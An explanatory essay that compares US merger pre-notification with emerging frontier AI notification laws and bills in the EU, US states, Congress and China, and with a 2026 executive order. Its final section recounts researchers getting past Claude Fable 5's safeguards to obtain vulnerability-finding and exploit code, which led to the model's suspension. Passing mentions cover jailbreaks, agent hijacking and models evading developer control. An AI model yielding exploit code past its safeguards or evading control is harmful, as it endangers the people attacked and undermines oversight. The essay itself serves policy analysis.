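# What merger review suggests about notifying regulators before AI systems are deployed

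## How merger notification works, and what an AI version would involve

Merger control is the part of competition law that governs companies buying, or combining with, other companies. Most mergers don't harm customers, and some help them, but competition law forbids those that remove a rival and leave customers with higher prices or less choice. Because a merger is hard to reverse, most countries with merger control require companies to report large deals to a regulator in advance and wait until it has had time to review them. More than 90 jurisdictions have some form of merger control, according to *Suspensory Effects of Merger Notifications and Gun Jumping* (2018), a paper from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The OECD's competition database records 9,894 notified mergers in 2024.

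A similar duty could require developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to report a capable system to a regulator and then wait before releasing it. Merger control is a useful guide to the likely problems with such a duty, because the US version is about fifty years old and researchers have measured some of its failures. Whether those failures would recur with AI depends on what notification does for a regulator, which is easiest to see in the years when American regulators worked without it.

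### Midnight mergers

*A New Era of Midnight Mergers* (Barrios and Wollmann, 2022) describes how Congress developed US merger law by closing one loophole after another. Congress banned anticompetitive agreements between firms in 1890, so rivals merged into single firms. It banned acquisitions of competing firms in 1914, so companies bought their competitors' assets instead. After Congress closed that loophole in 1950, rivals who wanted to merge kept quiet about it. By the time the government found out about these "midnight mergers", the firms had shared their information and combined their operations.

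The merger that most troubled Congress involved El Paso Natural Gas, the sole supplier of gas to customers in California, which bought a pipeline company that wanted to sell there too. The Department of Justice (DOJ) sued after the purchase. Baer (1996), who then headed the competition bureau of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in a speech that the government needed seven years to win in the Supreme Court and another ten to separate the companies. One estimate put El Paso's profit from keeping the business at $10 million a year.

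El Paso was an extreme case, but long delays were common. Congress found that a case brought after a merger took five to six years on average to resolve, and the buyer kept the profits in the meantime. The government won about 90% of its merger cases in that era but often got little effective relief. A study by Professor Elzinga, cited by Baer, rated the relief unsuccessful or deficient in 90% of the cases it covered. Only four cases came out well, and in three of those the merger had never closed. Representative Peter Rodino, quoted in the FTC's history of the period, compared undoing a completed merger to "trying to unscramble an omelet". During litigation, buyers replaced or sold the acquired firm's equipment and trademarks and moved or dismissed its staff, until a court had no separate business left to restore.

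Late discovery was part of the problem. Between 1956 and 1971 the government challenged 167 mergers but asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that holds a deal in place while the case goes on, in only 50 of them. Baer infers from this that regulators detected close to 70% of the problem mergers too late to ask for one. That is probably too strong, because the figure counts requests to courts and doesn't measure when regulators learned of the deals. In some of those cases the agencies may have known about the deal but lacked the time to prepare.

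An earlier FTC scheme suggests that advance notice alone was not enough. From 1967 the FTC demanded 60 days' notice of certain mergers in food distribution and cement. In 1969 it extended the demand to companies with at least $250 million in assets or sales that were buying a firm with at least $10 million. But it had no power to make companies wait, so they could report a deal, answer questions slowly and close on schedule. Baer judged that the scheme "proved inadequate".

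The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 required companies to report certain deals and then wait before completing them. Companies reported 861 deals in fiscal year 1979, the first full year of reporting, and 3,087 in fiscal year 1996.

### One deal, step by step

Suppose that in December 2026 a manufacturer with $1 billion in annual sales agrees to buy a competitor with $100 million in annual sales for $300 million. The companies first check the deal's value against the notification threshold, the measurable line above which filing is compulsory. The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) sets that threshold at $133.9 million from February 17, 2026. For deals worth up to $535.5 million, filing also depends on the size of the companies. Broadly, one side must have sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million. Above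 $535.5 million, the companies' size doesn't matter. This deal meets both the value and size tests, so both companies must file, and the buyer by default owes a fee of $110,000.

The filing goes to the FTC and the DOJ together. It contains the agreement, financial statements and the companies' own analyses of how the deal would affect competition. The Global Legal Post's *Merger Control Law Guide* (2026) allows ten business days for preparing the filing. Each company declares, under penalty of perjury, that it intends in good faith to complete the deal. The FTC's stated reason is that the agencies do not want to spend time on hypothetical transactions (reprinted in Collins, *Merger Antitrust Law*, 2026).

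The waiting period then starts and lasts 30 days, or 15 if the deal is a cash offer made directly to shareholders or a sale out of bankruptcy. During this time, the companies may plan how they will combine, but if they close the deal or the buyer starts running the target, they can be fined for gun-jumping. Meanwhile, the two agencies decide which of them will review the deal. According to the FTC's outline of the process, that agency can end the waiting period early, let it run out, or issue a second request.

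A second request is a demand for more documents and data, and it extends the waiting period. The companies cannot close the deal until about 30 days after both have substantially complied. Complying typically takes months and millions of documents. The agency can then drop the matter, negotiate a remedy, or ask a federal court to stop the deal. A remedy is a condition for approval, either structural (the company has to sell a business) or behavioural (the company promises to act in a certain way).

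The US agencies need a court order to block a merger. If none arrives in time, the companies may close the deal, so clearance (the end of a review without a prohibition) doesn't require a formal decision. Under the *Hart-Scott-Rodino Act*, an agency that let the waiting period lapse can still challenge the merger later, though The Global Legal Post calls such suits highly unusual.

If the price had been $100 million, the companies could have closed the deal without telling either agency. The merger might still have been illegal, because Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions of any size that may substantially lessen competition. The agencies can challenge deals that were exempt from reporting, and the FTC investigates some completed mergers that appear to have done harm. But the agencies have to find these deals first, and most US mergers are small enough to be exempt. Harmful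 deals going unreported is called under-notification. It happens when deals are exempt, when companies structure them to be exempt, or when companies break the law by not filing.

### Systems that ask for less

The US system is compulsory and suspensory, meaning that companies must file and cannot close the deal during the waiting period. Most countries do the same, with different time limits. The European Union allows 25 working days for a first review and 90 for an in-depth one, with possible extensions. In Japan the companies may close after 30 days even if the authority has not finished. In Brazil they must wait for a final decision, for which the authority has 240 days and a possible extension of 90. A slow review can therefore let a harmful merger close in Japan, while in Brazil it delays the companies.

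A country can also require companies to notify a merger without making them wait for clearance. When the OECD surveyed its members in 2018, Italy compelled companies to notify but let them close during the review, unless the authority opened an in-depth investigation and ordered a halt. Mexico gave its authority ten days from notification to order a halt. In the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand, notification was voluntary. Australia has since made it compulsory for deals above certain thresholds, and the law firm A&O Shearman points out that the country's general ban on harmful mergers still applies to deals below them. The Global Legal Post still describes the UK system as voluntary, with no duty to wait before closing, but with an exception for certain large digital firms.

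Companies still take a risk if they ignore the regulator in a voluntary system. The UK authority has no general standstill rule, but once it decides to investigate, it can order the companies to stop combining, as Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) explains, and it can make them reverse steps they have already taken. Some countries with compulsory filing have added a similar "call-in" power, which lets a regulator review a deal that fell below the threshold. The European Competition Network (2026), which brings together the EU's competition authorities, defended these powers in a joint statement and cited an OECD recommendation that governments consider having tools for harmful deals below their thresholds.

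The argument for the lighter systems is that a compulsory wait delays many harmless deals to catch a few bad ones, since authorities everywhere approve the vast majority of mergers without conditions. Unclear rules add to the burden, because companies pay lawyers to find out whether they must file, and regulators spend time answering their questions. The OECD therefore favours thresholds based on sales or assets over those based on market share. A company can look up its sales, but to know its market share it has to decide what the market is, which is a large part of what the regulator's review is for.

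### Information, time and leverage

Notification gives a regulator three things, and a system can supply one of them without the others.

Information means knowing that the deal exists and seeing the companies' own documents about it. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires "gatekeepers", the largest online platforms, to tell the European Commission about their planned acquisitions in the digital sector, and the Commission then informs national authorities. This duty provides only information. The FTC's 1969 scheme was much the same.

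The waiting period gives the regulator time to question customers and rivals, work out what the merger would do and prepare a court case while the two businesses are still separate. Under a voluntary system, the regulator can also gain time by ordering the businesses to stop combining, but only for deals it has noticed.

A regulator has leverage before a merger closes because the companies want to complete the deal and it can still delay them. Once the deal has closed, delay benefits the buyer. The second request uses this leverage by making the length of the wait depend on when the companies answer. Baer reports that this got the FTC a degree of cooperation it rarely saw in investigations of completed deals. The same pressure affects remedies. When the drug maker Hoechst bought Marion Merrell Dow in 1995, it agreed before closing to divestitures in four drug markets, and in the largest of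 them a new product appeared within a year at significantly lower prices.

Baer's favourite example closely resembles El Paso. In 1995 Questar, the only company carrying natural gas to Salt Lake City, proposed to buy half of Kern River, its only potential competitor there. The FTC's investigators found that Questar had already cut prices for some large customers to stop them switching. The FTC authorised a request for a preliminary injunction, the companies abandoned the deal, and Kern River resumed looking for customers. This took months, whereas El Paso took 17 years. Baer was defending a programme he helped to run and chose both cases, so the comparison doesn't measure the HSR Act's average effect. But it clearly shows how notification can help, because the FTC learned of the deal from a filing, had time to find the price cuts, and never had to win a trial.

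### The AI counterpart

An AI law needs a threshold too, and the usual candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten such as 10^26. A general-purpose model above a law's compute threshold is a frontier model, although the threshold differs between laws. Training compute has the same advantage that the OECD sees in sales figures, because a developer can count it without first deciding whether the model is dangerous. But it may be a poor guide to the harm a model will do, just as the price of a merger is a poor guide to the harm the merger will do.

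The regulator would review deployment, which means making a model available to outside users. Internal use, within the developer's own company, can start earlier. The systems of most concern here are AI agents, which are models with access to tools and software that let them carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running a program, with little supervision.

| Merger review | AI counterpart |
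|---|---|
| Notification threshold: deal value and company size | Training compute, perhaps combined with the developer's revenue |
| Filing: the agreement and the companies' analyses of competition | A description of the model, its safety test results and the plan for release |
| Waiting period: no closing | No deployment; internal use may or may not continue |
| Second request | A demand for more test results, or for access to the model, that extends the wait |
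| Clearance | Deployment may go ahead |
| Remedy: sale of a business, or a promise about conduct | Limits on users, tools or abilities; monitoring after release |
| Court challenge | An order against deployment |
| Gun-jumping | Deployment before filing or before clearance |
| Call-in power | Review of a model below the compute line |

A regulator may have less leverage over an AI developer than over the buyer in a merger. A buyer gets little out of a target it does not yet control, whereas a developer waiting to deploy a model can already use it internally. Delay therefore puts less pressure on the developer, unless the duty to notify also covers internal use.

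The main difference, though, is that a merger closes once, and the deal that closes is the deal the regulator reviewed. A developer keeps changing a model after releasing it. It may retrain the model, connect it to new tools or let it work for longer without a person checking, and customers may build the model into agents that the developer never tested. A review before deployment would cover only the first version. An AI law would therefore need a further trigger for substantial modification, meaning a change to a released model, or to how the developer offers it, that is large enough to create a new legal duty. Somebody would have to decide how large that is. A release is also far easier to reverse than a merger if the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off, whereas a court would have to separate two merged companies. But if the developer has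 published the model's files for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies.

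## What AI developers must already file, and when

Developers of the most capable AI models already have to file reports about them in the European Union and California, and New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers send some of these reports to a regulator and publish others on their websites. None of these laws includes a waiting period, so a developer can file and release the model on the same day. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, does not include one either. China comes closest to making developers wait, although its filing rule is not based on training compute.

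### Early notice in Europe

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities or reach are great enough for it to do harm across the EU market. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of exceeding that threshold or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs months ahead and know roughly how many operations they will use, so the notice can be due long before the model is finished. A developer may argue that its model carries no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, but the Commission decides.

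The Commission can also impose the same duties on a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It considers factors such as the model's abilities and number of users. This power is much like a call-in power in merger control.

Developers can sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments, to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories later give the Commission's AI Office a fuller document, the model report, which is due by the time they put the model on the EU market. It describes the model, the risks the developer tested for, the safeguards, and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. A signatory acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it has sent an interim one.

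These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The early notice may give the Commission months of warning, more than most merger regulators get. But a developer can release its model before the Commission has finished asking questions. A developer that answers slowly risks a fine or a withdrawal order later but can sell the model in the meantime, whereas a company that is slow to answer a second request delays its own merger.

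### Public reports in three American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer must publish a report on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on it.

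Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also include in their reports a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit those risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use, which can begin months before deployment.

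New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act follow the same pattern. Bullock (2026) calls the transparency provisions of the three laws "substantially identical" in *Congress Should Do Something*. The laws differ mainly in reporting deadlines and penalties, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared in June 2026. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while the other two states can impose up to $3 million for repeat violations. New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep an up-to-date filing on their ownership and business details.

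Illinois also requires developers to hire an independent auditor. The governor had not signed the bill when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote about it, but *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), from the US think tank AEI, lists Illinois among the states that have enacted such a law. The audit rules had not taken effect when Bullock wrote in July.

Bullock supports these laws but thinks a developer can satisfy them while disclosing very little. xAI complies with the California law by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only briefly and in general terms, and California has no realistic way to make it write a better one. Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, and the law doesn't explicitly give any agency the power to write detailed auditing standards. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being undemanding.

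Vague answers help companies less in US merger review, because the agency can respond with a second request, which requires more information and extends the waiting period. In California, a developer can release its model immediately whether its report is vague or detailed.

Defenders of the state laws argue that regulators don't yet know enough to set stricter rules. AEI argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, since acting too early could lock in bad policy and acting too late could leave the public exposed. This is a good reason to require reports, but a weaker one for allowing a release before anyone has read them, because a short wait would not commit the regulator to any particular safety standard.

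### China's filing rule

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. These requirements can apply to a model of any size, but not to one that a company uses only internally.

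China's older rules on algorithm filing give providers ten working days after launch to file, but in practice the regulator has expected providers of generative AI to finish filing before they open to the public. It can suspend a service that breaks the rules. This shows that a government can hold up AI releases, but the review concentrates on the content a service might produce, so it offers little evidence of how well a review would detect dangerous abilities.

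| Law | Notification threshold | Filing and timing | Recipient | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Notice within two weeks of crossing the line or expecting to; model report by market release for Code signatories | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Report before or at deployment; incidents within 15 days | The public; Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |
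| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | 10^26 operations | Report before or at deployment; incidents within 72 hours; ownership filing | The public; Department of Financial Services | Up to $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 operations | As in New York, plus independent audits | The public; state agencies | Up to $3 million for a repeat violation |
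| China's Interim Measures | Public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and algorithm filing, in practice before launch | Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension of the service |

### The FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would write much of the states' approach into federal law. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later training as well as the original run. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the original run and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scored well. Neither stage exceeds the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 does. A company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model.

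The bill then sorts developers by revenue and spending on AI development. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past 36 months and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. Because developers must meet both tests, a start-up that had spent $20 billion but had only $40 million in revenue would stay in the lowest tier, with the fewest duties. US merger law avoids this problem by ignoring the companies' size in the largest deals, and the FRONTIER Act could similarly ignore revenue above some level of spending.

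Every frontier developer would have to publish a report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new or substantially modified model. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, and send a new Under Secretary of Commerce a summary of the risks of internal use, normally every three months. Very large developers would need a licensed outside assessor, who would have access to their staff, records and systems and would report at least every six months.

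The bill would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Under Secretary. The statement would contain only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. Although this requirement resembles a licence, the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to reject a developer because its model is dangerous.

Under the bill, a very large developer can publish its required report and release a model on the same day. Suppose it plans to deploy a model on June 1. Its disclosure statement is already on file, and its assessor last reported in February. It publishes the report that morning and releases the model. The Under Secretary may know something about the model from the summaries of internal use, and could already have ordered an extra assessment. But the bill doesn't require the developer to wait for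 that assessment, or for anyone in government to read the report.

To stop a release, the Secretary of Commerce would have to issue an emergency order after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the bill lists, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or the model evading its developer's control.

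If the Secretary served a provisional order on June 5, it would take effect at once and last at most 45 days, until July 20. The developer would have until June 15 to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. If both sides used all their time, the decision would come on July 15, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time but must make a new finding for each renewal.

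This is stronger than US merger law in one respect, because the Secretary could halt a model without a court order, while the FTC and DOJ need one to block a merger. The Secretary's order could also stop internal use, and the developer could not normally challenge it in court until it became final. But the merger agencies get their first 30 days automatically, before they have found anything wrong, whereas the Secretary would get no time without first reaching a preliminary judgement that catastrophe was imminent. An agent with worrying test results that nobody yet understands might not meet that standard, even though it is a good candidate for a pause.

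The bill would also bar any other federal official from restricting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), a summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors. The text explicitly applies this limit to the president.

Fines would be up to $1 million a day for most violations and up to $10 million a day for breaching an emergency order. Detecting violations might be harder. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, points out that the bill lets the public report safety incidents confidentially but drops an earlier draft's protections for whistleblowers. Staff are often the only people outside management who know that a company missed a required filing, so dropping these protections probably makes companies more likely to under-notify.

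In July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a House bill that would have overridden state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier AI. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House referred it to committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By early December Trahan, a Democrat, had produced a revised version that leaves stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte is not formally on the new bill.

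### Rival bills

Senate leaders negotiated their own bill in late summer 2026, in talks run by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

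The Senate negotiators had not published their draft bill by mid-September, so its timing rules are unknown. A power to block releases works best if the government sees the model beforehand. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported disputes over how far the bill should go. The talks had stalled by September 29, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, thought it unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the November election. Hashim and colleagues did not include the draft in their December 4 list of serious frontier AI bills.

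Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had meanwhile been circulating its own bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), in The Next Web, reports that the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would make the bill harder for a regulator to use than the FRONTIER Act, because it combines that act's demanding standard with the need for a court order, which merger agencies also face. Evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

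Two proposals from early December go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment, so a developer could not use a model in-house while it waited. The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law.

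If the regulator does nothing, a model that needs a licence under the MONITOR Act stays unreleased, whereas merging companies under US law may complete their deal once the waiting period runs out. A law could combine the two approaches by making government evaluation compulsory but letting the developer release the model if the evaluator missed its deadline. That would protect developers from an understaffed agency, but it would also let a dangerous model through whenever the agency fell behind.

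### How a compute threshold ages

Almost all of these rules depend on a fixed number of operations, but each year developers need fewer operations to match an older model's abilities because they find better training methods and data.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, estimated how fast this happens. It used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, and measured how well the models predicted text. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Two years contain three such halvings, so a developer would need one-eighth as much compute at the end:

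10^26 × (1/2)^3 = 1.25 × 10^25 operations

A developer whose model just crossed the American threshold of 10^26 could therefore train an equally able one two years later with far less compute than that threshold. The new model would still be slightly above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but at the same rate the compute needed would fall to that level after about 27 months, so the EU's lower threshold delays the problem by a little over two years.

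The halving time is likely between about 5 and 14 months, so the compute needed after two years could be anywhere from 3.6 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 operations. The current rate could be quite different, because the data end before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, and predicting text is only a rough proxy for what an agent can do. But even at the slowest rate in the range, the compute needed falls by more than two-thirds in two years.

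Although falling compute needs are a reason to lower the threshold, developers keep buying more computing power, which is a reason to raise it. When the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, wrote about SB 53, outside analysts thought only a few models had crossed 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. As more developers cross the threshold, regulators will receive more filings, some of them for models well behind the leaders. The US merger threshold rises over time for a similar reason, since economic growth and inflation would otherwise make ever more ordinary deals subject to filing.

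The threshold should rise if the law is meant to watch the few most advanced developers. It should fall if the law is meant to catch any model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because such a model is no less dangerous when it costs less to train.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the compute and money thresholds but could not lower them. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in efficiency and to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. If a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations came to present such a risk, following that instruction would mean lowering the compute threshold, which only Congress could do. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must report every year on whether the state's definitions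 need updating.

Models below California's threshold already cause concern. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose latest models in 2025 fell below it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far more vulnerable than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic to hijacking, which means tricking an agent into following an attacker's instructions. That vulnerability depends on how carefully the developer trained the model to resist as well as on how much compute went into it.

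A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. The FRONTIER Act's definition counts the compute used to train the small model but doesn't mention the compute used to produce those outputs. A distilled model could therefore have much of the larger model's ability without its developer having to file a report.

Even so, compute is hard to replace as a trigger for filing. A developer can estimate it before training starts, which makes the EU's early notice possible. Large training runs are also expensive, so a compute threshold exempts most small companies and universities. The Senate negotiators wanted to cover the models with the most advanced capabilities, which is closer to the real concern, but those capabilities can't be known until the model has been trained and tested, and by then the developer may already be using it internally.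 Merger thresholds based on market share have much the same flaw.

The EU's design seems the best of the current ones. Developers must file for models above a compute threshold, and the Commission can use its judgement to designate smaller models. But the Commission has to hear about a smaller model from someone other than its developer, much as American regulators had to find out about mergers for themselves before 1976.

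## The US pre-release window and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

No American law requires an AI developer to wait before releasing a model. But in June 2026 the federal government made Anthropic withdraw two models three days after their release, and got OpenAI to hold back a third. Both interventions came within four weeks of an executive order that expressly ruled out mandatory approval.

Officials could already see some models early through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which tests models before release when developers agree. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, and the website Token Feed reported 40 reviews by then. CAISI cannot make a developer wait for the results. The James Madison Institute supported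 that limit and warned that a compulsory checkpoint would "inevitably become a tool of political power".

### A voluntary 30 days

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release broadly because of its hacking abilities. The White House then prepared an executive order on such models, and Politico published a leaked draft on May 22, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final order allows 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. The White House had invited AI executives to a signing in late May but abruptly postponed it, Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*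 (2026).

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. The order sets its own notification threshold, based on what a model can do. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

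The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Suppose a developer gives the government access to a model on August 2, partners on September 1 and the public on September 22. The government has 30 days before any outside company can use the model, and 51 days before the public can.

Unlike a merger waiting period, the 30-day window is a maximum, so a developer that offers five days of access still complies with the order. Officials who find something worrying on the last day cannot issue a second request, and the developer may release the model anyway. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licence or "preclearance". Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have created a permit system without a supporting statute.

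The order sets no penalty for staying out, but developers may still have reasons to take part. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advised clients of the law firm Skadden that companies outside the system could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

Unlike a compute threshold, the NSA's tests can catch a model trained with little compute, but they cover only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the order unless it was also good at hacking. Because the tests require a working model, the government may learn about a model much later than the European Commission does under its compute rule.

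### The framework nobody has published

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On August 3, the White House announced that it had met the deadline but would not describe the framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*.

Companies reviewed the framework at the White House the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" among those present. Most public knowledge of the framework comes from people briefed on the meetings, who described its contents to reporters.

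Axios' *Scoop* reported that the framework covers closed models, whose files the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies will take part in the review, with no single office in charge. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the tests more relevant to what the public will get but leaves less time to fix serious problems.

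Axios also described limits on employees' access to a model during the 30 days, along with secure storage and detailed logs of who uses it. If those limits apply to the developer's own staff, they would restrict internal use and give the developer a reason to want the review to end quickly.

The framework exempts open models, whose files anyone can download. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption. It spares the developers of these models, many of them small, a review that might delay them. But it also exempts releases that nobody can recall, which are only useful to review beforehand.

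The secrecy of the NSA's threshold creates a separate problem for smaller developers. An AI start-up can't look it up the way a company planning a merger can look up the filing threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the NSA's threshold. A start-up can ask, but until it gets an answer it doesn't know whether to allow an extra month before launch. The three labs that commented on the draft have a much better idea of what to expect.

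Twenty-eight groups, from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could strengthen their hold on the market and help them capture their regulator. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the White House generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its discussions. That report is hard to reconcile with Forlini's account of smaller companies at the August meeting, although the White House could have invited a few and excluded most.

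The NSA has reasonable grounds for keeping the tests themselves secret. If it published them, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worry the agency. The coalition accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts. But this doesn't explain hiding the timetable, the names of the officials in charge or the way to apply. A White House official told Axios that just because something is unclassified "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Under US merger law, companies' filings are confidential but the rules are public.

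The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. Neither the government nor a developer appears to have publicly identified a model that has gone through the finished version. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after August and described its preparations for releasing a model with such strong hacking abilities, but it isn't publicly known whether Astra went through the framework. Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July, before the framework was complete. So there is no public evidence yet on how long these reviews take or what they find.

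### Three days on the market

Officials were still designing the framework when the first serious dispute arose. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong protections against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

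The government was already familiar with these models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers in the weeks before the launch, and together with Anthropic's own staff they spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says none of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's protections across a wide range of dangerous tasks.

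The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department. It barred the company from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States.

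The directive took effect immediately or, according to Quartz (2026), with about 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic and the government seem to have disagreed about how much the Amazon report proved. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It then tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the report. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also find them, and every model it tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

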